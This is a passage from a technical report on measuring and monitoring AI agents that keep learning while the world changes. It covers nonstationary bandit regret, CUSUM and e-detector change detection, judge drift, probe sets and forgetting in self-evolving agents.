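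The log from before a break may become useful again if the old conditions return. *Non-Stationary Off-Policy Optimization* (2020) uses a change detector or a model of hidden states to divide a log into stretches with different conditions, and learns a separate policy for each. After a redesign that has no precedent, an operator can still train a prediction model on the old log, as Liu and colleagues do, but needs data from the new website to correct the model.

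## What is the best an agent can do when the best action keeps changing?

Before blaming an agent for falling short, an operator needs some idea of how well any agent could have done, which a forecast of one policy's value doesn't show. Some shortfall is unavoidable, because an agent takes time to notice each change. Researchers have worked out how much is unavoidable by studying *nonstationary bandits*, problems in which the actions' success rates change over time.

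### Fixed and moving benchmarks

Suppose the refund agent has two methods and handles 10,000 requests. Method A succeeds 70% of the time and method B 50%, until the shop redesigns its website halfway through. After that, A succeeds 40% of the time and B 60%. Either method alone would complete 5,500 requests, while using A before the redesign and B after it would complete 6,500. The table shows three agents' average results.

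| Agent | Requests completed | Regret against the best fixed method | Dynamic regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always uses A | 5,500 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Switches to B 1,500 requests after the redesign | 6,200 | −700 | 300 |
| Switches to B at once | 6,500 | −1,000 | 0 |

The agent that never learns has no regret against the best fixed method, although for half the period it does 20 points worse than it could. *Dynamic regret* compares the agent with the best action at each step:

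Σₜ [maxₐ μₜ(a) − μₜ(aₜ)]

Dynamic regret is the sum, over all steps, of the difference between the success rate of the best action at that step and that of the action the agent took. Regret against the best fixed action instead compares the agent with the single action that does best over all steps. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, point out that the gap between these two benchmarks can grow in proportion to the number of steps. Low regret against the best fixed action therefore doesn't guarantee low dynamic regret.

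### Discarding old results

The UCB (*upper confidence bound*) algorithm scores each action by its average reward plus a bonus for uncertainty, and takes the action with the highest score. For rewards between 0 and 1, the bonus is √(ξ ln t / N), where t is the current time step, N is the number of times the agent has tried the action, and ξ is a constant. When the rewards an action gives change over time, its average includes too many old rewards to reflect its current value.

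Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, simulated 10,000 steps with three actions. Action 1 succeeded 50% of the time throughout, and action 2 succeeded 30% of the time. Action 3 succeeded 40% of the time, except between steps 3,000 and 5,000, when its success rate was 90%. UCB found the improvement quickly because it had seldom tried action 3, so that action's bonus was still large. After action 3 got worse again, UCB took a very long time to return to action 1. If it had used action 3 for all 2,000 good steps, that action's average would need another 8,000 uses at 40% to fall to 50%, and only 5,000 steps remained. Action 1 had a larger bonus because it was used less, but this shortens the wait only somewhat.

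*Sliding-window UCB* fixes this by using only recent results:

1. At each step, look only at the last τ steps.
2. For each action, calculate its average reward in that window and count its uses there.
3. Add the bonus, using the count from the window.
4. Take the action with the highest total.

If the agent hasn't tried an action within the window, it has no evidence about that action and tries it again. *Discounted UCB* uses all the results but multiplies each one's weight by a factor γ, slightly below 1, at every step. This gives it a memory of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. Both algorithms did much better than ordinary UCB in the simulation with sudden changes and in a second one where one action's success rate rose and fell smoothly.

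The operator has to choose the window length τ. Garivier and Moulines recommend τ = 2√(T ln T / Υ) for T steps with Υ abrupt changes, which is about 430 steps for 10,000 requests and two changes. Regret then grows roughly as √(ΥT). If nothing changes, UCB's regret grows much more slowly, as ln T.

No agent can both keep its regret growing slowly in a fixed world and respond quickly to change. If an agent tries an inferior action only 10 times in 10,000 requests, there must be a stretch of at least 900 requests in which it never tries that action. If the action became the best one during that stretch, the agent wouldn't notice. Garivier and Moulines used this argument to prove that an agent whose regret grows as ln T in a fixed world must have regret of order T/ln T in some changing world, which is nearly the worst possible. To notice when an inferior action improves, an agent has to keep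 trying it regularly, which adds regret even when nothing changes.

### Restarting under a variation budget

Counting changes works badly for drift, where the success rates move a little at every step. Besbes and colleagues instead limit the total movement with a *variation budget* V, an upper limit on the sum, over all steps, of the largest change in any action's success rate at that step. A sudden fall of 50 points uses as much of the budget as a slow slide of 50 points.

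Their algorithm, Rexp3, runs an existing method called Exp3 and restarts it at fixed intervals:

1. Give every action the same weight.
2. Choose an action at random, mostly in proportion to the weights but with a small extra chance for each action.
3. Divide the reward by the probability of the chosen action, as in off-policy evaluation, and raise that action's weight according to the result.
4. After Δ steps, discard the weights and begin again.

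A short interval wastes effort on relearning, while a long one leaves the agent with outdated weights. With K actions, Exp3 loses at most about √(KΔ) in one interval compared with the best fixed action for that interval. There are T/Δ intervals, so this part of the regret is about T√(K/Δ). The best fixed action for an interval can itself fall behind the best action at each step, which costs at most 2VΔ in total. The sum of the two parts is smallest when Δ is proportional to K^(1/3) × (T/V)^(2/3), and the regret is then proportional to

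(KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

For two methods, 10,000 requests and V = 1, the recommended interval is about 520 requests.

If the total amount of change, V, is fixed, an agent that runs ten times as long has 4.6 times the regret, so its loss per request falls by more than half. If the world keeps changing at the same speed, V grows in proportion to T, and the loss per request stays around (KV/T)^(1/3) however long the agent runs. Halving that loss would require the world to change one-eighth as fast. An agent can therefore learn well and still stop getting closer to the best possible policy.

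Besbes and colleagues proved that no algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case. In their hard example, one randomly chosen action is slightly better than the others for a while, and then the advantage moves to another random action. The advantage is just small enough that no agent can reliably identify the best action before the advantage moves.

They also simulated Rexp3 with two actions whose success rates rose and fell in waves. With V = 3, regret grew about as T^0.70, close to the predicted T^0.67. When V grew as the square root of T, the measured exponent was 0.92, compared with a predicted 0.83. The prediction is an upper bound on regret with an unspecified constant, so faster growth over a limited range of T doesn't contradict it, but the mismatch is a reason not to use the formula for precise forecasts.

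### How long a window to use

The same trade-off limits how precisely anyone can measure a policy's current value. Suppose an operator averages the last W results, a single result has standard deviation σ, and the true value moves by v per step. The noise in the average is σ/√W. The results are on average about W/2 steps old, so the average is out of date by about vW/2. The total error is

σ/√W + vW/2

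Setting the derivative to zero gives W^(3/2) = σ/v, so the best window is

W = (σ/v)^(2/3)

For a success rate near 50%, σ is 0.5. With a drift of 0.0001 per step, the best window is 5,000^(2/3) ≈ 290 steps.

| Window | Noise | Staleness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 points | 0.2 points | 7.3 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 0.5 points | 5.5 points |
| 290 | 2.9 points | 1.5 points | 4.4 points |
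| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 5.0 points | 6.6 points |
| 5,000 | 0.7 points | 25.0 points | 25.7 points |

The smallest total is 1.5 × (σ²v)^(1/3), so it grows with the cube root of the speed of change, as the regret per request does. Minimising the mean squared error instead of this total gives a window about 26% longer.

A cleverer method than averaging would face the same limit. Suppose a policy's value has been 50% for a long time, and we want to tell whether it is still 50% or has begun to rise by 0.01 percentage points per step. About 420 steps after the rise began, the best possible test would separate the two cases by only one standard error, and the value would already have risen by 4.2 points. An operator who knows the direction and speed of the drift can correct for it, as trend forecasts do, but only by assuming that the trend continues. Without that assumption, the speed of change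 limits how precisely anyone can measure the current value.

The speed per step, v, depends on traffic. If a frozen refund agent loses 2 points a month while handling 10,000 requests a month, v is 0.000002. The best window is then about 4,000 requests, or 12 days, and the error is about 1.2 points. With a tenth of the traffic, the agent's value changes ten times as much between requests, and the error rises to about 2.6 points.

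When an operator compares an agent with a frozen control, the suitable window length depends on how fast the agent's lead changes, not on how fast either score changes. If both versions lose 2 points a month, the lead stays the same, so the operator can use a much longer window for the lead than for the scores.

### Adapting without knowing the speed of change

The formulas for the window, the discount and the restart interval require knowing how much the world will change. Suk and Kpotufe (2021), in *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits*, credit Auer and colleagues with the first algorithm that achieves the optimal rate when the number of changes is unknown. *A New Algorithm for Non-stationary Contextual Bandits* (2019) presents an algorithm that does the same for problems in which the best action also depends on the request.

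Suk and Kpotufe's own algorithm, META, shows how this can work:

1. Begin an episode with every action as a candidate, and choose among the candidates at random.
2. Drop an action when the data show that it has lost too much compared with another action over some stretch of time.
3. At random moments, bring the dropped actions back for a trial period, or *replay*.
4. When no candidates remain, start a new episode.

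META uses replays of many lengths because a replay of m steps can detect a gap of roughly 1/√m. Short replays detect large changes quickly, and long ones detect small changes. Long replays can lose more reward, so META starts them less often. At 10,000 steps into an episode, it starts a 64-step replay about once every 800 steps and a 1,024-step replay about once every 3,200.

*Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (Wei and Luo, 2021) generalised the approach with MASTER, which can make many existing learning algorithms adaptive. MASTER schedules copies of the base algorithm to run for different durations, and always follows the shortest active copy while the longer ones pause. It restarts everything if rewards rise far above an earlier estimate of what was possible, or fall far below the current estimates. Over T steps with L stretches of constant conditions and a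 total change of V, its regret grows roughly as the smaller of √(LT) and V^(1/3) × T^(2/3) + √T. No algorithm could improve on that rate, even if it were given L and V.

But this rate leaves out constants and logarithms, which can be enormous. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, calculated that MASTER's two tests can't trigger a restart in fewer than 1.24 billion steps. For the simplest bandit, with two actions and Wei and Luo's settings, the figure is 143 billion. In shorter runs, MASTER in effect restarts at random. Its regret bound also exceeds T, the most an agent could lose, until about 4 × 10¹⁴ steps. A shop with 10,000 requests a month would need over 10,000 years to reach 1.24 billion. Cursor Tab, with 400 million requests a day, would get there in about three days, but the bound would take about 2,700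 years to become informative. In the paper's simulations, MASTER consistently did worse than algorithms that restart when a dedicated change detector raises an alarm.

### Changes that aren't worth tracking

Dynamic regret can also set an impossible standard. In the coin-toss bandit that Liu and colleagues used to define non-stationarity, an oracle that sees each toss would take action 2 whenever that action was certain to succeed, and would average 0.9 per step. No real agent can predict the toss, so the optimal agent chooses action 1 every time and averages 0.8. Its dynamic regret grows by 0.1 per step forever, which would make it look like a poor learner.

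When the coin is tossed very rarely, the fixed benchmark has the opposite problem and is too low. An agent can earn close to 0.9 by trying action 2 and keeping it while it succeeds, whereas the benchmark of always taking one action earns 0.8. An agent could beat this benchmark easily and still be far from optimal.

An algorithm that tries to learn about every change can also perform badly. *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2022) describes a game in which a player chooses between two coins at each step and earns a dollar for heads. The first coin lands heads 99% of the time. The second either always lands heads or always lands tails, with equal probability, and at each step there is a 99% chance that a new coin, drawn the same way, replaces it. The best strategy is to toss the first coin every time, which earns an average of 99 cents per step.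 Thompson sampling draws a plausible success rate for each coin and picks the coin with the higher one. It therefore tosses the second coin almost half the time and earns at most 75 cents per step on average, giving up money to learn about a coin that will probably be gone at the next step.

Liu and colleagues' alternative, *predictive sampling*, changes what the agent draws:

1. Draw a plausible sequence of all future rewards, given the results so far.
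2. Calculate what reward to expect from each action now if that future were the true one.
3. Take the action with the highest expected reward.

In the coin game, future tosses reveal little about the current second coin, so its expected reward always lies between about 0.25 and 0.76, and the agent never tosses it. In an unchanging world, future rewards would reveal an action's success rate exactly, so predictive sampling makes the same choices as Thompson sampling. Predictive sampling did better than Thompson sampling in all the changing environments that Liu and colleagues simulated. However, it needs a model of how the world changes, and exact sampling is practical only for some simple models.

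Suk and Kpotufe also measure dynamic regret, which compares the agent with the best action at each step, but they count only *significant shifts*. An action incurs significant regret if, over some stretch of n steps, its total loss compared with the best action at each step reaches about √(Kn), where K is the number of actions. A significant shift occurs only when every action has incurred significant regret since the last shift, so that no safe choice remains. With two actions and a constant gap of 20 points, the worse action becomes unsafe after about 50 steps. With a gap of 10 points it takes 200 steps, and with a gap of 1 point it takes 20,000. If the old best action recovers sooner, the change doesn't count. Apart from constants and logarithms, the regret of their algorithm, META, depends on the number of these shifts, which the algorithm doesn't need to be given. *Tracking Most Significant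 Shifts in Infinite-Armed Bandits* (2025) applies the idea to problems with infinitely many actions.

In Min and Russo's simulations, regret depended on how long each action stayed the best, while the speed of the fluctuation shared by all actions had almost no effect. They also constructed a problem in which every agent's loss per step is at least proportional to √(K/τ), where τ is how long each action stays the best. The unavoidable loss therefore halves when τ is four times as long.

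When the best action changes too fast to track, one proposal is to compare the agent with a *satisficing* sequence of actions, which is good enough and easier to follow than the best sequence. One version allows at most m switches between actions. Another stays with an action until it falls more than a chosen amount behind the best. A shop might choose 3 points if smaller differences aren't worth finding.

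Liu and colleagues suggest comparing the agent with an oracle that knows the past rewards of every action, including those the agent didn't take, but can't see the future. In the coin-toss bandit, this oracle and the optimal agent both earn 0.8, so the optimal agent has no regret.

### What an operator can measure

Regret bounds apply to a particular algorithm under particular assumptions. The results above generally assume that the world changes independently of the agent's actions, which is false when the agent's generosity attracts dishonest claims. They also assume a limited set of actions, and the bounds grow with the number of actions, K. An agent that writes its own notes has a practically unlimited number. An operator can come closer to meeting this assumption by letting a bandit algorithm choose among, say, five sets of instructions.

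Dynamic regret can't be calculated directly in a live system, because that requires knowing the success rate of the best action at every step. It can be calculated in a simulated shop, where the designer sets the success rates, but the result then depends on how realistic the simulated changes are.

With live data, an operator can estimate the gap between two particular actions, and Suk and Kpotufe build META on this fact. The total gap between an action and one fixed alternative is never larger than the action's dynamic regret, and weighting the logged results gives an unbiased estimate of that gap. Suppose the refund agent used method A for 90% of its last 1,000 requests, and A succeeded 40% of the time and B 60%. The estimated gap is 20 points, with a standard error of about 5. Always using B would have produced about 180 more successes, so the agent's dynamic regret is at least about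 180 requests, subject to sampling error.

An operator can repeat this for successive windows and add up the losses. In the example at the start of this section, the agent that always uses A has no regret over a single window of 10,000 requests. Over ten windows of 1,000, it has a regret of 1,000, provided that it tries B often enough to estimate B's success rate. Very short windows are too noisy, and picking the method that looks better in each window biases the total upward. If the two methods were equally good and the standard error of their estimated difference was 5 points, an agent that mostly used A would appear to lose about 2 points per request. Splitting each window's records, as when choosing a policy from a log, removes that bias.

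These estimates can't reveal a better method that the agent never tried. To find one, the operator needs some deliberate exploration or a rival agent for comparison. The agent's lead over a frozen control can't reveal such a method either, but it is easier to measure and shows whether adapting has helped, which is the practical question. The control's own score also gives a rough estimate of v, and therefore of how precisely anyone could know the agent's current value.

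## How can a change in the world be told from a change in the agent?

A lasting fall in a frozen control's success rate suggests that the world, or the way the operator measures success, has changed. But the control's score moves by chance, so an operator who reacts to every bad day will end up reacting to chance variation. *Change detection* is the branch of statistics used to decide when the evidence of a lasting change is strong enough to act on. Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, trace it to factory quality control in the 1920s.

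The standard method is *CUSUM*, short for "cumulative sum", which E. S. Page published in 1954. Suppose the frozen refund agent normally completes 60% of requests, and the operator wants to know if this falls to 50%. CUSUM works as follows:

1. Start a running score at zero.
2. After each task, add the logarithm of how much more likely the result is at a 50% success rate than at 60%. A failure adds ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.223, and a success adds ln(0.5/0.6) = −0.182.
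3. If the score is now below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise an alarm if the score passes a threshold b.

Two failures, three successes and another failure, in that order, would take the score to 0.22, 0.45, 0.26, 0.08, 0 and 0.22. While the control succeeds 60% of the time, the score falls by 0.020 per task on average, so the resets keep it near zero. If its success rate drops to 50%, the score rises by 0.0204 per task on average.

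The additions are the same as in Wald's sequential test, but the reset is new. Without it, 5,000 tasks at 60% would bring the score down to about −100, and the score would need another 4,900 tasks at 50% to climb back to zero. The reset also gives an estimate of when the change happened, which is the last time the score was at zero. The operator can compare this estimate with the dates of website releases and model updates.

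### False alarms and delay

CUSUM will raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough, so its designers can only control how often false alarms happen. The *average run length* is the average number of tasks before an alarm when nothing has changed. The *expected detection delay* is the average number of tasks between a change and the alarm. With threshold b, the average run length is at least e^b, and the delay is about b/D, where D is the average rise in the score per task after the change. Wang and Xie note that when false alarms are rare, no method can have a much shorter delay for the same average run length.

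To allow one false alarm per 10,000 tasks, the operator can set b = ln(10,000) = 9.21. The delay is then about 9.21/0.0204, or roughly 450 tasks. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only ln(10)/0.0204 ≈ 113 tasks to the delay.

The bound e^b is very conservative. With b = 9.21, the actual average run length in this example is more than 500,000 tasks. An operator who can simulate the unchanged control could lower the threshold to about 5.1, which still gives one false alarm per 10,000 tasks and cuts the delay to about 210 tasks. The table gives approximate delays for detectors designed for falls of different sizes.

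| Fall in the control's success rate | Delay with b = ln(10,000) | Delay with b set by simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 60% to 40% | 110 tasks | 70 tasks |
| 60% to 50% | 450 tasks | 210 tasks |
| 60% to 55% | 1,800 tasks | 590 tasks |
| 60% to 58% | 11,100 tasks | 1,900 tasks |

Only tasks the control handles count, so if it gets 10% of 10,000 requests a month, collecting 450 tasks takes about two weeks. The run length before a false alarm is an average, so even if it is 10,000 tasks, there is about a 10% chance of a false alarm in the first 1,000.

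The operator can run the same kind of detector on the agent's lead, using paired requests as in the betting test. This takes longer. If the agent lost its entire 8-point lead, detection would take about 2,400 requests, even with half the traffic going to the control.

### When the normal success rate varies

CUSUM assumes that the operator knows the success rate before the change and that this rate is constant. If the control's normal rate were 55% instead of 60%, the score in the example would not tend to rise or fall, and chance alone would trigger an alarm about every 2,200 tasks. This is a practical problem because a real shop's success rate varies with its mix of requests.

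Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve it with a version of the betting test. Imagine that a new gambler with a wealth of 1 joins before every task, and that all the gamblers bet that the control's success rate has fallen below 60%. A failure multiplies everyone's wealth by 0.5/0.4 = 1.25, and a success multiplies it by 0.5/0.6 = 0.83. If Lₙ is the multiplier for task n, the total wealth is

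Mₙ = Lₙ × (Mₙ₋₁ + 1)

As long as each task has at least a 60% chance of success, the game never favours the gamblers, so on average their total wealth can't exceed the money they brought, which is 1 per task. If the alarm sounds when the total reaches 10,000, the gamblers must have brought at least 10,000 on average by then, so the average run length is at least 10,000 tasks.

The success rate can vary between 60% and 90%, and tasks can depend on earlier ones, because the argument assumes only that the chance of success never falls below 60%, whatever has happened before. An operator who wants to ignore small dips can lower this limit to 58%, but detecting a fall to 50% then takes about 710 tasks instead of 450. If the size of the fall is unknown, the operator can average several e-detectors with different stakes.

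Shin and colleagues applied an e-detector to the scores of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, and set it to run for at least 1,000 games on average before a false alarm. They assumed only that no margin exceeded 80 points and that before any improvement the team lost by at least one point on average. The detector raised an alarm in the 2014–15 season, after the star player LeBron James had returned to the team.

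*Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (2026) later showed that thresholding a weak form of e-detector can reproduce any alarm rule that controls the average run length. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) relaxed the conditions on e-detectors so that they can monitor data such as text.

### Which score to monitor

The adapting agent's own score is a poor signal of a change in the world, because the agent may recover before the evidence builds up. *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models that forecast electricity use, weather and traffic. Each model was frozen, and a small program adjusted its forecasts and learned from the errors. When the researchers introduced a lasting change, an e-detector monitoring the frozen model's errors raised an alarm within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs. It raised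 no alarms in 45 runs when it monitored the errors of the adjusted forecasts.

The same experiments show how easily a guarantee can fail. Each forecast covered the next 96 steps, so consecutive errors shared 95 of their 96 outcomes. In a simulation in which nothing changed, this overlap raised the number of runs with a false alarm from 2 or 3 out of 60 to 58 or 59. An operator would make the same mistake by giving a detector the average of the last 100 tasks after every task. Counting each task once avoids this overlap. In Han and colleagues' real data, the errors were also dependent in other ways, so the e-detector's guarantee did not hold. The 28 alarms therefore show where the signal is, but not how reliable the detector would be elsewhere.

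An automatic response to an alarm can do more harm than the change that triggered it. In Han and colleagues' weather data, a disturbance lasted three steps. When a monitor reset the learning program after an alarm, the errors of two of the three forecasting models grew out of control. The third model's final error was between 2.57 and 3.06, compared with 0.36 without the monitor. It is better to treat an alarm as a reason to find out what changed.

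### Three signals together

A *probe set*, a fixed collection of tasks saved from an earlier period, can show how the new agent would perform under old conditions, which a live control can't. Suppose the refund shop keeps a working copy of its old website and regularly runs both versions of the agent on 500 old requests. Together with the live scores, the results fill in all four cells of the table at the start of the report.

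The control's score on the probe set is the first thing to check, because any lasting change in it points to the hosted model, the tools or the scoring. The table covers the other common patterns. "Steady" means only that no change is large enough to detect.

| Control on live tasks | Agent's lead | Probe set | Most likely explanation | What else it could be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Rises | Agent rises, control steady | Gain | A small real gain plus some learning from the probe tasks |
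| Steady | Falls | Agent falls, control steady | Regression | A fault in something only the agent uses, such as its memory search |
| Falls | Steady | Both steady | The world became harder for both | A change in how live tasks are scored |
| Falls | Rises | Both steady | The world changed and the agent adapted | A broken tool that only the control still uses |
| Falls | Falls | Both steady | The world changed and made the agent's lessons harmful | A regression on tasks missing from the probe set |
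| Rises | Shrinks | Both steady | Easier tasks, which both versions mostly complete | A small regression |
| Steady | Rises | Agent falls, control steady | Over-specialised agent | Probe tasks that no longer matter |
| Steady | Steady | Agent rises, control steady | Measurement fault: the agent learned from the probe tasks | A real gain on tasks that customers rarely bring |
| Any | Any | Control moves | Measurement fault | A fault in the hosted model or tools that also affects customers |

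Scoring is a common weak point because many operators use a language model as the judge. If the provider updates that model, both versions' live scores can fall together, as they would if the world had become harder. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tells these causes apart using 200 answers that people have already graded. The current judge re-grades one of them after every five live items. The answers and human grades never change, so a shift in the gap between human and machine grades can come only from the judge. One betting test monitors this gap and another monitors live quality. If the gap test raises an alarm first, or within a set number of items after the live test does, the rule attributes the change to the judge.

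Li tested the rule on data from two real changes. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge moved the average scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the method detected this in all 60 runs. When Li gave the judge stricter instructions, the rule identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs. In half of those runs the product had also become worse, but the rule can't report both changes. A common alternative, which repeats an ordinary test on recent results after every item, raised a false alarm in 75% of runs with no change.

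The re-grading has to be frequent. With 50 graded answers and one check every 20 items, the rule wrongly identified the product as the cause in 48 of 60 runs, because the live test signaled long before the gap test did. The human grades can also become outdated if people's standards change.

### Gaining in one regime and losing in another

The over-specialised agent in the table does better on current tasks and worse on old ones. This can easily happen when an agent keeps all its lessons in one prompt, because room is limited and new rules may push out old ones. A rule that suits one kind of request may also be wrong for another. Forgetting is harmless if the old conditions are gone for good, but it is a loss if they return or if the new tasks only add to the old ones, as Cossu and colleagues point out.

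Live traffic can't reveal the loss while the old kind of task is absent. The remedy is to save a frozen copy of the agent, a *checkpoint*, at the end of each period, and score every checkpoint on tasks from every period. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, did this with agents that ran on Gemini 3.6 Flash and learned from blocks of 50 tasks. The agents weren't told when one block ended and another began. There were four streams of tasks:

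- *Topic drift*: questions about three different databases in turn.
- *Workflow drift*: requests with missing details, which the agent should ask about, then complete requests, which it should carry out at once.
- *Domain drift*: simulated science experiments, then tool use, then database questions.
- *Compound drift*: two database topics followed by the two kinds of request.

After each block, the researchers ran the frozen checkpoint eight times on every held-out task from every group, with 50 or 90 tasks per group. For the compound stream, that means 8,000 attempts for the starting agent and four checkpoints. Let A[t, k] be the success rate on group k after t tasks, and Bₖ the starting agent's success rate on that group. If group k's block ends at task τₖ and the stream ends at task T, then

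plasticity: Pₖ = A[τₖ, k] − Bₖ

forgetting: Fₖ = max(0, A[τₖ, k] − A[T, k])

Plasticity is what the agent gained during the group's block, and forgetting is what it lost afterwards. A third measure, *interference*, is the average drop below Bₖ before the group's block began.

The clearest case is the workflow stream with GEPA, a method that rewrites a section of the agent's prompt. The table gives the checkpoints' success rates, rounded to whole numbers.

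| Checkpoint | Requests with missing details | Complete requests |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 54% | 77% |
| After learning from requests with missing details | 69% | 79% |
| After learning from complete requests | 56% | 84% |

GEPA gained 15.5 points on requests with missing details and then lost 13.0 of them. The agent asked for the missing details in 29.8% of attempts after the first block but only 11.2% after the second, because the rewritten prompt told it to act without asking. An operator who saw only the second block's live tasks would have seen the agent improve.

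The next table averages the results over the four streams, in percentage points compared with the starting agent.

| Method | What it changes | Gain at the end | Gain just after each block | Interference plus forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | Stored notes | +2.5 | +3.3 | 1.9 |
| GEPA | Part of the prompt | +3.7 | +6.2 | 4.3 |
| Meta-Harness | Prompt, memory files and code | +1.4 | +2.2 | 2.1 |

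Methods that learned more in a block tended to lose more elsewhere, which Chen and colleagues describe as a trade-off. Some of this pattern comes from the formulas, because a lucky score at the end of a block raises both plasticity and forgetting. Forgetting and interference also include falls but not rises, so noise alone makes them positive. If the difference between two checkpoints has a standard error of 2 points, an agent that never changed would appear to forget 0.8 points on average. The starting agent itself scored between 77.1% and 79.2% on complete requests in different streams, so gaps of a point or two between methods mean little. GEPA's 13-point loss is far too large to be noise of this kind.

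The agents' prompts also show how the losses happened. When the new requests arrived in the compound stream, GEPA compressed seven sections on databases from 3,386 characters to 1,034, and the 4-point gain on one database disappeared by the end of the stream. In the domain stream, it added new sections and kept the old ones word for word, and it forgot nothing.

ReasoningBank searches for the most similar past task, which worked when the groups were very different. But in the workflow stream, the two kinds of request were worded almost identically, and by the end 52% of requests with missing details retrieved a note from the opposite workflow. The gain on those requests fell from 12.5 points to 4.5.

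Mixing the tasks together didn't solve the problem. When Chen and colleagues shuffled the compound stream's four groups, GEPA's gain at the end fell from 5.8 points to 0.9, as rules for the different groups competed for space in the prompt.

### Do agents notice changes themselves?

An agent that recognised a change in the world could protect its old lessons and look for new ones. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight language models can do this. In each of 256 episodes, an agent chose one of four actions for each of a series of cases in a field such as finance or healthcare, under a hidden rule. It could try out cases of its own design to learn the rule, and it saw how well its decisions had turned out. Partway through, the rule changed without warning. One factor stopped mattering, another began to matter, and the effect of a third reversed.

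On a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect ones 100, the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 67.3, GPT-6 Sol scored 61.9 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 8.1. The six models that did clearly better than chance before the change lost 26.9 points on average in the first batch of cases after it, and at the end they were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier level. The researchers also asked the agents to describe the rule before and after the change, and the two descriptions were identical in 36.3% of the episodes where they could be compared.

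The change explains only part of the difficulty, since scores were 6.2 points higher on average without it. Letting agents keep earlier cases in view raised scores by 9.4 points, while forcing them to try more cases lowered scores by 2.0. This suggests that the agents often chose uninformative cases. The hidden rules are much simpler than a real workplace, and the eight models didn't include OpenAI's larger GPT-6 Astra, so the numbers may not carry over to the strongest agents. Even so, the results are a good reason not to rely on an agent to report that its world has changed.

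Software around the agent can do some of this checking. *GLOVE* (Yin and Du, 2026) treats each stored memory as a guess about how the environment behaves. When an action repeatedly leads to an outcome that was rare in the stored records, the program tries the action several more times and replaces the old records with the new results. If the situation can't be repeated, the program stops using the doubtful memory and can't correct it until the agent meets the situation again, which may take a long time if the situation is rare.
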